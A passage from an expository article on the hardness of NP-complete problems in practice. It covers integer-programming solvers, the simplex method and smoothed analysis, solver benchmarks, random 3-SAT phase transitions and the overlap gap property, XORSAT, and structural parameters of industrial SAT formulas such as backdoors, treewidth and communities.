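Before the search, *presolve* simplifies the problem. If a fifth project cost 15, presolve would set its variable to 0 and remove it. It can also tighten constraints. For variables that are 0 or 1, 5x + 5y ≤ 9 allows the same whole-number solutions as x + y ≤ 1, but only the second form excludes fractional solutions such as x = 1 and y = 0.8.

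*Primal heuristics* search for good solutions without proving anything about them. Examples are rounding and swapping items in a known solution. For instance, replacing a with c and d improves the company's solution from 19 to 21. Finding a good solution early lets the solver discard many more branches. AI systems now write some of these heuristics.

SAT solvers and integer-programming solvers are good at different things. Suppose five exams all clash with one another and a university has four time slots. An integer program can have a 0-or-1 variable for each pairing of an exam with a slot. Each exam needs a slot, so the variables must add up to at least 5. No slot can hold two of these exams, so they must add up to at most 4. The relaxation therefore has no solution, and the same argument works whenever there are more clashing exams than slots. A basic CDCL solver cannot add up constraints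 like this and struggles with larger versions. On the other hand, if every clause in a formula has at least two literals, setting every variable to ½ satisfies the first relaxation, which therefore gives no information about whether the formula has a solution.

### The simplex method

A solver may have to solve thousands or even millions of relaxations. Each is a *linear program*, a problem with linear constraints and no whole-number requirement. The usual way to solve one is the *simplex method*, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947. The solutions of a linear program form a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, and if there is a best solution, one is normally at a corner. The simplex method moves along an edge from one corner to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better, which in a linear program means that no other solution is better. Each move is a *pivot*, and the *pivot rule*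 determines which edge to take. After a branch or a cut, the solver can continue from the previous relaxation's solution, so it often needs only a few more pivots.

In practice, the number of pivots grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables and constraints, according to Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*. In the worst case it can be exponential. Victor Klee and George Minty showed this in 1972 with slightly squashed cubes. One such cube consists of the points that satisfy

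0 ≤ x ≤ 1, x/10 ≤ y ≤ 1 − x/10, y/10 ≤ z ≤ 1 − y/10,

and the goal is to make z as large as possible. A route along the edges passes through all eight corners, with z rising each time: 0, 0.01, 0.09, 0.1, 0.9, 0.91, 0.99 and 1. Another edge leads directly from the first corner to the last. A pivot rule that takes the long route needs seven pivots instead of one, and in a version with 50 variables it needs about 10¹⁵. Dantzig's own rule takes the long route if the cube has suitable proportions. Researchers have since found bad examples for almost every major pivot rule.

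Linear programming is nevertheless not NP-hard, unless P = NP. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time, so the exponential worst case is specific to the simplex method. But no version of the ellipsoid method has worked satisfactorily in practice, and *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes how researchers got "astonishing computational results" by replacing it with a form of the simplex method that has no polynomial guarantee. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar found a polynomial-time method that was also practical. Solvers now often use methods derived from Karmarkar's for large linear programs, and the simplex method for the relaxations inside the search.

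### Smoothed analysis

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation for the simplex method's speed in 2001 and published it in full in 2004. In their *smoothed analysis*, an adversary picks the worst linear program with d variables and n constraints, scaled so that the numbers in the constraints are at most 1. Random noise then changes each of those numbers by an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, but leaves the function to be maximised unchanged. The *smoothed complexity* of a method is its expected running time on the altered program, for the adversary's worst choice. With no noise this is the ordinary worst case, and with a great deal of noise it is an average over random programs. A small σ preserves most of the original program's structure.

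Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method needs at most on the order of n⁸⁶d⁵⁵/σ³⁰ pivots. This is polynomial, although the number is useless as a prediction. Later researchers reduced it, and Bach and Huiberts have brought it down to the order of

σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4).

If σ shrinks to a hundredth of its value, this bound grows tenfold, while Spielman and Teng's grows by a factor of 10⁶⁰. Bach and Huiberts also proved that no pivot rule can have a bound that grows much more slowly than this as σ shrinks. This is because some programs, even after noise is added, have corners so far apart that every route between them has on the order of σ^(−1/2) edges, ignoring smaller factors.

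The simplex method in these proofs follows the *shadow vertex* rule. It starts at a corner that is optimal for some other objective and gradually changes that objective into the real one, moving to a new corner whenever the old one stops being optimal. The corners on this route all project onto the outline of the polyhedron's shadow on a suitable plane, so the method makes at most as many pivots as the shadow has corners. Noise makes a shadow with a huge number of corners unlikely. Bach and Huiberts got their better bound by choosing the starting objective at random.

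The squashed cube shows why noise helps. With 50 variables, the first pivot of the long route improves the objective by only 10⁻⁴⁹. The long route depends on extremely fine details of the numbers, which measured or estimated data rarely have.

This probably explains only part of the method's speed on real problems. The noise alters every coefficient, including the zeros, and in real linear programs nearly all coefficients are zero. One test problem in *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann 2019, extended March 2026) has 1.5 million constraints and 126 million variables, but each variable appears in only two constraints on average. (COPT, a commercial solver, solved it on a graphics processor in under seven minutes.) Commercial solvers also mostly use other pivot rules, and the proven bound is still far above the number of pivots they need.

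The theorem explains even less about integer programs. It helps explain why each linear relaxation is quick to solve, but not why the solver often needs so few of them. The number of relaxations is usually the bigger obstacle. Bixby reports that difficulty in solving the linear relaxations prevented a solution in only about 2 per cent of real-world integer programs.

### How much faster solvers have become

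In late 2007 Bixby tested twelve versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, dating back to 1991. He ran them on identical modern computers, on 1,892 problems he had collected from companies and universities over almost twenty years. He calculated the average speed-up from each version to the next, and multiplied these to get a total speed-up of more than 29,000 times. The largest step, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when the developers systematically added ideas that researchers had published over the previous thirty years but that commercial solvers had hardly used. Gurobi, a newer solver that started out about as fast as the last of these CPLEX versions, became 16 times faster by 2012. Better software alone therefore made solvers about 470,000 times faster over the whole period. For linear programs, Bixby found that between 1988 and 2004 software became about 3,300 times faster and computers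 about 1,600 times faster.

Bixby worked at Gurobi, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the company's chief executive, who produced these speed-up figures, had an incentive to show large gains. It also notes that the figures understate the speed-up when an old version ran out of time, because the calculation used the time limit instead of the longer, unknown time that version would have needed.

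More recent estimates of the speed-up also include gains from hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a study in which Koch and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from 2020 with solvers from around 2001. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites the Koch study and a later one, and puts the total speed-up since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

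If a method takes 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem with n variables, making it 470,000 times faster would let it handle only about 19 more variables in the same time. In practice, solvers gained much more than that. Bixby thinks that in 1998 it became possible, arguably for the first time, to solve a significant fraction of non-trivial real-world problems with a solver's default settings. So on many real problems, either the solving time must grow far more slowly than 2ⁿ, or the improved solvers must have changed how fast it grows.

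### Solved and unsolved instances

The standard test collection for integer programs is MIPLIB, which Bixby and two colleagues started in 1992. Its maintainers call an instance "easy" if an off-the-shelf solver can solve it within an hour on an ordinary desktop computer, "hard" if someone has solved it but only with more time or special methods, and "open" if nobody has reported solving it. Solving an instance means finding the best solution and proving it is the best, or proving that no solution exists.

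The current edition of MIPLIB dates from 2018. Judging by the lengths of MIPLIB's published lists of names, about 31 per cent of its instances were open at first, and about 21 per cent were still open in January 2026. The share of easy instances rose from about 62 to 70 per cent. The number of variables does little to distinguish easy instances from open ones, as these examples from MIPLIB's *tag collection* show.

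| Instance | Variables | Constraints | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ofi | 420,434 | 422,587 | easy |
| neos-787933 | 236,376 | 1,897 | easy |
| comp07-2idx | 17,264 | 21,235 | easy |
| comp12-2idx | 11,863 | 16,803 | open |
| gasprod1-1 | 10,920 | 27,695 | open |
| gasprod1-2 | 10,752 | 27,169 | easy |
| d20200 | 4,000 | 1,502 | open |
| bley_xs1 | 3,243 | 3,290 | open |

The two instances whose names begin with "comp" are university course timetables, and the larger one is easy. The two "gasprod" instances come from the same source and are almost the same size, but only one has been solved.

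The best known solution to an open instance may be close to the optimum or far from it. For d20200, several years of attempts lowered the best known value only from 12,240 to 12,237, so it may already be close to the optimum. For kosova1, the best known value was once 357, and updates listed by MIPLIB had reduced it to 6 by 2024. *MIPLIB Benchmark Records* lists ten open instances for which the Local-MIP heuristic found new best solutions, none of them proven optimal. The records can also be wrong. In 2023, MIPLIB's maintainers reported that an instance they had marked as having no solution did have one. Most integer-programming solvers calculate with rounded numbers and, unlike competition SAT solvers, do not supply a proof that another program can check.

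Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University regularly tests solvers on a benchmark set of 240 MIPLIB instances, allowing two hours for each. The maintainers chose these instances partly because at least one existing solver could handle them. In the latest results, from March 2026, COPT solved 219, while two free solvers, HiGHS and SCIP, solved 162 and 136. Overall, HiGHS took about seven times as long as COPT. Gurobi solved 227 in 2023 but is missing from the newest tables, as are CPLEX and Xpress, another leading commercial solver. The makers of CPLEX and Xpress withdrew in 2018 after Gurobi used a selection of the results in its advertising, for which Gurobi apologised. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* reports that in a slightly older round of tests, the participating solvers together solved 93 per cent of the set.

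Finding a solution is often much easier than proving it optimal. Another of Mittelmann's tests measures how quickly solvers find good solutions to the 233 instances in the set that have solutions. HiGHS found a valid solution for 212 but proved optimality for only 97. The solver cuOpt, running on a graphics processor, found a valid solution for 225 and proved optimality for 57.

### The travelling salesman

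In the travelling salesman problem, branch and cut has produced both exact solutions and very small gaps. The integer program has one variable for every pair of places, which is 1 if the tour goes directly between them and 0 if not. Each place must have exactly two links, but this would still allow several separate loops, such as one around Seoul and another around Busan. To exclude them, the program needs a further constraint for every group of places, requiring at least two links between the group and the rest. With 100 places there are more than 10²⁹ such groups. The solver first solves the relaxation without these constraints, then looks for ones that the solution violates, adds them and solves again. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* describes solvers proving a solution optimal under more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ constraints, nearly all of which never had to be added.

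Researchers used these methods to find a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and prove that no shorter one exists (University of Waterloo, *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*). The problem has 3.36 billion variables. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes it as the largest solved instance based on a road map. A chip-making instance solved in 2006 is slightly larger, with 85,900 points. For an earlier tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments, the search split the problem into 386,025 subproblems, and the whole computation used 97 years of processor time, spread over many processors and six months.

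Small instances of the traveling salesman problem are now easy to solve. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* includes a shortest tour of 383 mountain peaks, which a desktop computer found and proved optimal in 0.88 seconds. There are more than 10⁸²¹ possible tours of those peaks.

For much larger instances, the researchers accept a gap between the length of the tour they find and a lower bound on the length of any tour. A heuristic finds the tour by repeatedly replacing a few links with shorter ones, and a relaxation gives the bound. The group's tour of 1,331,906,450 stars is at most 1.0038 times as long as the shortest, which is unknown, according to a quotation from its website in the comments on geeknews's forum post, *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*.

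### When approximation is hard too

Max-3SAT, which asks for a setting that satisfies as many clauses as possible, is hard even to approximate, and researchers know how closely it can be approximated when every clause has exactly three literals. Setting every variable by coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of these clauses on average, because a clause fails only if all three of its literals are false, which happens with probability one in eight. An algorithm can achieve at least this fraction without randomness by setting the variables one at a time, always picking the value that gives the higher expected number of satisfied clauses if the remaining variables were set by coin toss.

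Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that, for any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to satisfy a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses, even in formulas where some setting satisfies all of them. His reduction turns each instance of an NP-complete problem into a formula. If the answer to the instance is yes, some setting satisfies every clause, and if it is no, every setting satisfies less than 7/8 + ε of them. An efficient algorithm that always satisfied at least 7/8 + ε of the clauses in satisfiable formulas could therefore tell the two cases apart, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

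This is also a worst-case result. It implies that every efficient algorithm does hardly better than random assignment on some satisfiable formulas, such as certain outputs of Håstad's reduction, but it does not imply this for formulas from chip design. CDCL solvers often satisfy every clause of an industrial formula, though such formulas also contain clauses of other lengths.

The same is true of tours. The best efficient algorithm known to work on every instance guarantees only a tour slightly less than one and a half times as long as the shortest, provided that going directly from one place to another is never longer than a detour. Even under this condition, guaranteeing a tour within 0.8 per cent of the shortest is NP-hard. Walking times between bars roughly satisfy the condition, yet the Korean tour of 81,998 bars is exactly optimal. The researchers had no guarantee in advance that their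 solver would finish, and its proof of optimality applies only to those bars.

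## Random instances and the threshold where they become hard

An NP-hardness theorem is about the worst instance of each size. To ask how hard a typical instance is, one has to say where the instances come from, and the easiest source to study is a random generator. In *random 3-SAT*, a program builds a formula with n variables and rn clauses. For each clause, it picks three different variables at random and independently negates each with probability 1/2. The difficulty of the formulas depends heavily on r, the *clause-to-variable ratio*.

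### The easy-hard-easy curve

In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor tried to explain why most cases of NP-complete problems seemed easy. They generated random instances of four problems and measured how much work a backtracking search needed. One problem was to decide whether a round trip along the links of a network can visit every point exactly once. When the network has few links, such a trip almost never exists and the search soon runs out of options, while a network with many links has lots of these trips and the search quickly finds one. The work rose steeply in between, near the number of links at which the chance that a trip exists jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

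Graph colouring behaved the same way, but only after the researchers had simplified the graphs, for example by removing every point with fewer neighbours than there were colours. These simplifications solved every "hard" graph they had constructed by hand. For the graphs the simplifications did not solve, the hard region for three colours was at about 5.4 links per point. Earlier researchers had missed it because so many of their graphs were trivial. Cheeseman and colleagues conjectured that every NP-complete problem has a critical value of this kind, with the hard instances around it, and that problems in P have none, except perhaps at one fixed, small size.

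Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) ran the best-known version of the experiment in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*. They ran DPLL, the backtracking search without learning, on random 3-SAT formulas with different ratios of clauses to variables. Cook and Mitchell (1997) show the results for 50 variables in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*. At ratios below 3, DPLL solved most formulas very quickly. The median number of steps then rose to a sharp peak near 4.3, where about half the formulas were satisfiable. Above 6, the formulas were somewhat harder than at low ratios but far easier than at the peak. As the number of variables grows, the change from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable happens over a narrower range of ratios, which converges on about 4.27.

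A formula with few clauses has so many solutions that most guesses leave at least one of them reachable. When there are many clauses, a wrong guess soon leads to a conflict. Near the peak in difficulty, a solver can set a large share of the variables before an early wrong choice leads to a conflict.

The curve depends on how the formulas are generated. Many earlier experimenters had built clauses by including each possible literal with some fixed probability, and Cook and Mitchell report that DPLL needed at most two or three backtracks on some of these formulas, even with thousands of variables and tens of thousands of clauses. In 1979 Goldberg had proved that DPLL is fast on average on formulas from such a generator. Four years later, Franco and Paull showed that this was due to the generator, since a fixed number of random guesses would almost always find a solution.

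Cook and Mitchell report that most formulas with ratios below the hard region are trivial to satisfy, but that Gent and Walsh (1994) studied rare ones that took DPLL an extremely long time. Better backtracking methods seem to handle many of these exceptions.

### Locating the threshold

A short calculation gives an upper limit on the ratio at which solutions disappear. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, as in the coin-toss argument for Max-3SAT, so it satisfies all rn clauses with probability (7/8)^(rn). There are 2ⁿ assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

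2ⁿ · (7/8)^(rn).

By the *first-moment bound*, the probability that a formula has a solution is at most the expected number of solutions. If r is above log 2 / log(8/7), or about 5.19, this expected number shrinks towards zero as n grows, so almost every formula is unsatisfiable.

The true threshold is lower than the average number of solutions implies, because a tiny fraction of formulas have enormous numbers of solutions and pull the average up. At a ratio of 5, a formula with 1,000 variables has more than 100 billion solutions on average, yet almost every such formula has none.

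Solutions come in large groups because many variables in a solution can change without violating any clause. A variable must keep its value only if it supplies the only true literal in some clause. Three literals can satisfy a clause in seven ways, and in three of these only one literal is true. In a random formula that a given assignment satisfies, the average variable therefore supplies the only true literal in 3r/7 clauses, where r is the ratio of clauses to variables. At a ratio of 5 this is about 2.1, and the probability that a variable supplies the only true literal in no clause is e^(−2.1), or about 12 per cent. With 1,000 variables, any one of roughly 120 could be flipped and the formula would still be satisfied.

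A better bound comes from counting only the solutions in which switching any single variable from false to true would make a clause false. Every satisfiable formula has at least one such solution, because we can start from any solution and keep switching variables to true until every remaining switch would make a clause false. According to Cook and Mitchell, counting only these solutions lowers the bound to 4.642, and also considering switches of two variables lowers it to 4.598.

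The figure of 4.27 comes from precise but non-rigorous methods that physicists developed for disordered magnets. Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that the transition is sharp, but he did not rule out that the critical ratio keeps changing as n grows. In *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (2014), Ding, Sly and Sun proved that for clauses of k literals, with k large enough, there is a single threshold at the value the physicists had predicted. Their proof does not cover k = 3. For large k, the threshold is close to 2^k · ln 2, about half a clause per variable below the first-moment bound.

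### Clusters and frozen variables

For long clauses, the known fast algorithms stop finding solutions at densities well below the threshold where solutions cease to exist. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) puts their limit at about (2^k/k) · ln k clauses per variable, where k is the number of literals in each clause. For k = 20, that limit is about 157,000, while the threshold is near 727,000. Almost every formula between the two has solutions, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one.

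The arrangement of the solutions changes at about the ratio where the algorithms fail. Below it, most solutions form a single set connected by steps that each change a few variables. Above it, almost all solutions fall into exponentially many separate *clusters*. Two solutions in different clusters differ in a constant fraction of the variables, and any path of such steps between them passes through assignments that break a constant fraction of the clauses.

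At higher ratios, the clusters contain many *frozen variables*, which have the same value in every solution in the cluster. If a search gives one of these variables the wrong value for the cluster it is approaching, it cannot fix the mistake with a few local changes. Even closer to the threshold, a handful of clusters contain most of the solutions.

Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina based an algorithm, *survey propagation*, on this picture in 2002. For each clause and each variable in it, the algorithm estimates the probability that, in a randomly chosen cluster, the clause's other variables are all frozen at values that don't satisfy it, which forces this variable to satisfy it. It computes each estimate from those for neighbouring clauses and repeats this until the estimates converge. It then fixes the variable with the strongest bias, simplifies the formula and starts again.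 When no strong bias remains, a local search assigns the remaining variables.

On 3-SAT this works well, and it has solved formulas with a million variables at a ratio of 4.2. Even simple local search does better than DPLL on such hard formulas. The WalkSAT algorithm repeatedly picks a false clause and flips one of its variables, chosen sometimes at random and sometimes by how many clauses the flip would satisfy. Cook and Mitchell describe an experiment on formulas with 2,000 variables and 8,480 clauses, about half of which should be satisfiable. WalkSAT solved about half of the formulas, taking an average of an hour each, while DPLL was impractically slow on many formulas with much more than 400 variables.

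Some researchers therefore suspect that frozen variables, rather than clusters themselves, make formulas hard. They designed a version of survey propagation that can undo its choices, and conjectured that it works until a few clusters dominate. Gamarnik doubts this for long clauses, because a few clusters dominate only far above the ratio at which all known algorithms fail. Hetterich has proved that, for long clauses, the standard form of survey propagation also fails beyond that ratio.

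### The overlap gap property

None of this hardness follows from P ≠ NP, which concerns only the worst case. For a few problems, such as computing the permanent of a matrix, researchers have proved that a fast method for random instances would give a fast method for all instances. Gamarnik regards such a proof as out of reach for problems like random k-SAT, so he and others try to rule out particular kinds of algorithms instead.

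Their main tool is the *overlap gap property*. A problem has this property if there are two distances such that any two solutions are either closer together than the smaller one or further apart than the larger one. (For optimisation problems, the definition uses near-optimal solutions.) The first-moment method can show where such a gap lies. Take random 10-SAT with 700 clauses per variable, just below its threshold of about 709. The expected number of pairs of solutions that differ in a fraction x of the variables is about

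2ⁿ · C(n, xn) · (1 − 2/2¹⁰ + (1 − x)¹⁰/2¹⁰)^(700n),

where C(n, xn) is the number of ways to choose the variables that differ. The expression in brackets is the probability that both assignments satisfy a clause. Each falsifies it with probability 1/2¹⁰, and both do so only if they agree on all ten of its variables. With 1,000 variables, the expected number of pairs that differ in half the variables is in the millions, but for a fifth of the variables it is below 10⁻⁴⁴. As n grows, all pairs that differ in between 2 and 38 per cent of the variables disappear. *Clustering of solutions in the random satisfiability problem* uses this kind of argument to prove that clusters exist for large enough k.

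The gap rules out success for every *stable* algorithm, meaning one whose answer changes only slightly when the formula changes slightly. To prove this, researchers take two independent random formulas, turn the first into the second by replacing one clause at a time, and run the algorithm on every formula along the way. Because the first and last formulas are independent, their solutions are far apart. The algorithm's answer changes only slightly at each step, so its distance from the first answer must at some point fall inside the gap, which means at least one of the answers is not a solution. The proof needs a stronger gap that also separates solutions of different formulas in the sequence. Versions of the proof that compare several solutions at once extend the result down to roughly the ratio where known algorithms stop working.

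Several important classes of algorithm are stable. *Local algorithms* set each variable using only the clauses within a fixed number of steps of it. *Low-degree polynomial* methods compute each variable's value from a polynomial in the instance's data, and the proofs hold for degrees up to order n / log n. This class includes many other methods, such as approximate message passing (a relative of survey propagation) and the quantum method QAOA when run for a few rounds. For related problems, such as finding a large set of unlinked points in a random graph, *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits, Low-Degree Polynomials, and Langevin Dynamics* (2020) also covers low-depth Boolean circuits. None of these proofs rules out a fast algorithm that is not stable.

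### Random formulas with no solution

Above the threshold, a solver has to prove that no solution exists. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, for every fixed ratio r, there is a constant ε > 0 such that a random 3-SAT formula almost never has a resolution proof of unsatisfiability with fewer than 2^(εn) steps. Since the basic CDCL search produces resolution proofs, it needs exponential time on almost all random formulas above the threshold, whatever its rules for branching and restarting.

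In these formulas, only a set containing a constant fraction of all the clauses can be contradictory. Each clause contains three variables from anywhere in the formula, so a small set of clauses mentions enough different variables that each clause can be satisfied by a variable of its own. A resolution proof therefore has to combine information from a constant fraction of the clauses, and along the way it must derive very long clauses. Each long clause excludes so few assignments that the proof needs exponentially many clauses.

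The theorem also applies to the "easy" side of the curve at high ratios, although ε becomes smaller as the ratio rises. Formulas there were easy only at the sizes people tried, because the work still grows exponentially. Crawford and Auton (1996) measured this growth for a refined version of DPLL. According to Cook and Mitchell's summary of the results, the average work grew roughly as 2^(n/19.5) near the threshold and 2^(n/68) at higher ratios. With 400 variables, the first expression is about 1.5 million and the second about 60.

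Vardi and colleagues held the ratio fixed, increased the number of variables and timed three solvers: GRASP, CPLEX and CUDD, which represents a formula's solutions as a diagram. On the other side of the peak, each solver's median running time changed from polynomial to exponential growth at some ratio, but apparently not at the same ratio for all three.

### Random XORSAT

All these signs of hardness also appear in a problem that is in P. In *3-XORSAT*, each constraint is an equation such as x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ = 1, where the variables are 0 or 1 and ⊕ means addition with 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The equation holds if an odd number of the three variables are 1. Here is a small system:

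1. x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ = 1
2. x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₄ = 0
3. x₁ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄ = 0

Adding equations 1 and 2 cancels x₁ and x₂ and leaves x₃ ⊕ x₄ = 1. Adding equations 1 and 3 leaves x₂ ⊕ x₄ = 1. So x₂ and x₃ are both the opposite of x₄, which means they cancel in equation 1 and leave x₁ = 1. The variable x₄ can have either value, so the solutions are (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). This method is Gaussian elimination, and it takes on the order of n³ steps for n variables, or about a billion for a thousand variables.

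Local search does badly even on this small system. If every variable starts at 0, only equation 1 fails. Flipping x₁ repairs it but breaks the other two. Flipping x₂ or x₃ also repairs it but breaks equation 2 or 3, respectively, and flipping x₄ leaves all three broken. Six of the 16 assignments break exactly one equation, and no single flip turns any of them into a solution. The two solutions differ in three variables, and any route between them that flips one variable at a time passes through an assignment that breaks at least two equations.

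*Introduction to Phase Transitions in Random Optimization Problems* (2007) reports that large random 3-XORSAT systems stop having solutions at about 0.918 equations per variable, and that the solutions split into clusters at about 0.818. Both thresholds can be explained by removing equations that are easy to satisfy. If a variable occurs in only one equation, a solver can set that equation aside and choose the variable's value at the end. Removing the equation may leave other variables with only one occurrence, so the solver can repeat the step. Below 0.818, this almost always removes nearly everything, and the solver can then work backwards to a solution in linear time. Above 0.818, a large *core* remains, in which every variable occurs at least twice. The core's solutions are far apart, and each one produces a cluster in which the core's variables always have the same values. At 0.918,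 the core starts to have more equations than variables, and the solutions disappear.

*Limits of Sequential Local Algorithms on the Random k-XORSAT Problem* (Yung, 2024) cites reports that random XORSAT is also extremely difficult for general SAT solvers, and perhaps the hardest random problem for methods like WalkSAT. Equations must be written as clauses for a SAT solver, and an equation with three variables needs four. Elimination often produces equations with many variables, and one with 50 needs 2⁴⁹ clauses, more than 500 trillion. A step that is quick in algebra can therefore be impossibly long in resolution. Some solvers, such as CryptoMiniSat, look for groups of clauses that encode equations and apply Gaussian elimination to those equations.

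Yung also used the overlap gap property of the core to prove that a class of local algorithms fails on random k-XORSAT. These algorithms set the variables one at a time, in random order, based on the equations near each variable. For k of at least 13, they almost always fail between the clustering point and the threshold, even if they compute exact probabilities whenever the nearby equations form a tree. The result covers local versions of survey propagation. Gaussian elimination still solves every one of these systems.

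This limit doesn't apply to elimination, because elimination isn't stable. If the right-hand side of equation 1 in the example changes from 1 to 0, and the solver sets x₄ to 0 both times, its answer changes from 1, 1, 1, 0 to 0, 0, 0, 0, so changing one digit of the input changes three of the four variables.

XORSAT therefore refutes the conjecture of Cheeseman and colleagues that problems in P have no such transition. 2-SAT also refutes it, because it has a threshold at exactly one clause per variable, though they believed it had none. A threshold, clusters and an overlap gap are evidence that certain methods will fail, but they don't show that the problem is hard for every method, because a formula's statistics may not reveal the algebra that makes it easy. *Relationship between clustering and algorithmic phase transitions in the random k-XORSAT model* (2007) studies XORSAT together with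 NP-complete problems that have the same random structure, so this structure alone cannot distinguish XORSAT from them. Nobody has found a shortcut like elimination for random 3-SAT or proved that none exists.

### Random and industrial formulas

Even small changes to a generator can make the clause-to-variable ratio a poor predictor of hardness. According to Cook and Mitchell, requiring every literal to occur equally often in a random 3-SAT formula moves the hard region from a ratio of about 4.3 to about 3.6 and makes the formulas there much harder for DPLL. Industrial formulas differ from random ones far more than this, and the ratio is of little use for predicting how hard they are.

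A single student who takes five exams makes an exam timetable with four slots impossible. A solver that finds those five exams can stop there, however many others the university has. If instead there are 1,000 exams that clash at random, each with ten others on average, the expected number of groups of five exams that all clash with one another is less than one in ten million. When a random problem of this kind has no four-slot timetable, the contradiction almost certainly involves a large part of the problem, as in Chvátal and Szemerédi's formulas.

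## What makes industrial formulas easy

Many industrial formulas seem to have structure that makes them easier to solve. For over twenty years, researchers have tried to capture it in a *structural parameter*, a number computed from a formula and meant to explain how hard it is to solve. A good parameter needs a theorem showing that formulas with favourable values are quick to solve, and its values must also correlate with the running times of real solvers. In *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) knew of no parameter that met both conditions for a large fraction of industrial formulas.

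### Backdoors

Sometimes a few variables cause all the difficulty. Suppose a formula has 100,000 variables and at most three literals per clause, and every three-literal clause contains at least one of 20 particular variables. Once those 20 have values, each of these clauses is either true or has at most two literals left. The remaining formula is a 2-SAT instance, which is quick to solve. The 20 variables have 2²⁰ possible settings, so solving about a million 2-SAT instances decides the whole formula.

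Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003), in *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity*, called such a set of variables a *backdoor*. The definition assumes a fast method that solves some formulas but not all, such as unit propagation or the 2-SAT algorithm. A set of variables is a *strong backdoor* if the fast method can decide what remains of the formula after any setting of those variables. It is a *weak backdoor* if at least one setting lets the fast method find a solution, so only satisfiable formulas have one. Given a strong backdoor of b variables, a solver needs at most 2^b runs of the fast method. If the backdoor isn't given, the solver can try every set of b variables. That takes polynomial time for any fixed b, but a formula with 1,000 variables has more than 10⁴¹ sets of 20.

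Williams and colleagues reported backdoors in real-world problems and suggested them as one reason solvers handle large instances so well. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017) summarises later research, which found that many satisfiable industrial formulas have weak backdoors containing only about 1 per cent of their variables, compared with about half in random formulas. However, among the formulas in an early study, weak backdoor size did not correlate strongly with solving time.

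One per cent of a million variables is still 10,000, and no solver can try all 2^10,000 settings. A solver with a weak backdoor also has to guess the right values for its variables, and *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) describes backdoors that are easy to find but whose values are hard to choose. Bounding the time needed for an unsatisfiable formula would require a small strong backdoor. Zulkoski and colleagues considered it infeasible to find any useful upper limit on the size of strong backdoors in their formulas.

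These definitions also ignore clause learning. Zulkoski and colleagues therefore defined an *LSR backdoor* (learning-sensitive with restarts) as a set of variables that is enough for a CDCL solver to branch on, if it visits their settings in a suitable order. Learning and restarts can make a large difference. For some formulas with N variables, the smallest LSR backdoor has on the order of log N variables, but a solver that learns without restarting needs a constant fraction of all N. (Their proof assumes a solver that backtracks one decision at a time instead of backjumping.)

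The LSR backdoors that researchers found in industrial formulas contained 35 per cent of the variables on average, compared with 64 per cent in random formulas. These figures are only upper limits. The researchers computed each backdoor from the record of a solver that had already solved the formula, so it can help to describe a successful run but can't be used to predict one.

### Treewidth

Another approach is to draw a graph with a point for each variable and a link between any two variables that share a clause. For the chain of implications in the first section, this graph is a line. A solver could work from one end to the other, storing only which values of the current variable are still possible.

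*Treewidth* measures how much such a solver would have to store for a more complicated graph. Its definition arranges overlapping groups of variables, called bags, in a tree. Every linked pair of variables must appear together in some bag, and the bags containing any one variable must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. *Pathwidth* is defined the same way, except that the bags form a line.

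An algorithm can process the bags one at a time, storing which settings of the current bag are compatible with the part of the formula it has already covered. If the width is w, a bag has at most 2^(w+1) settings, so the total time is exponential in w but linear in the length of the formula. The maximum number of settings per bag is 2,048 at a width of 10 and more than 10⁹⁰ at a width of 300.

Industrial formulas often have large treewidth, and Li and colleagues cite measurements by Robert Mateescu showing that this is true even of some easy ones. Zulkoski and colleagues computed upper bounds on the treewidth of industrial formulas that averaged 32 per cent of the number of variables, which is far too high for an algorithm that relies on small treewidth to be practical. CDCL solvers don't use such an algorithm, so small treewidth would not by itself explain why they are fast.

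### Communities

Engineers build circuits and programs from modules, so one would expect the formulas that describe them to have variables in closely linked groups, or *communities*. The usual measure is *modularity*. For a given division of the graph into communities, it is the sum, over all communities, of

(share of all links that lie inside the community) − (share of all link ends that belong to the community)².

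The second term is roughly the share of links that would lie inside the community if the links were random. Ten separate groups with equally many links each contribute 1/10 − 1/100, for a total of 0.9. A formula's modularity is the highest value over all divisions of its graph. It averaged 0.75 for the industrial formulas in Zulkoski and colleagues' collection and 0.14 for the random ones.

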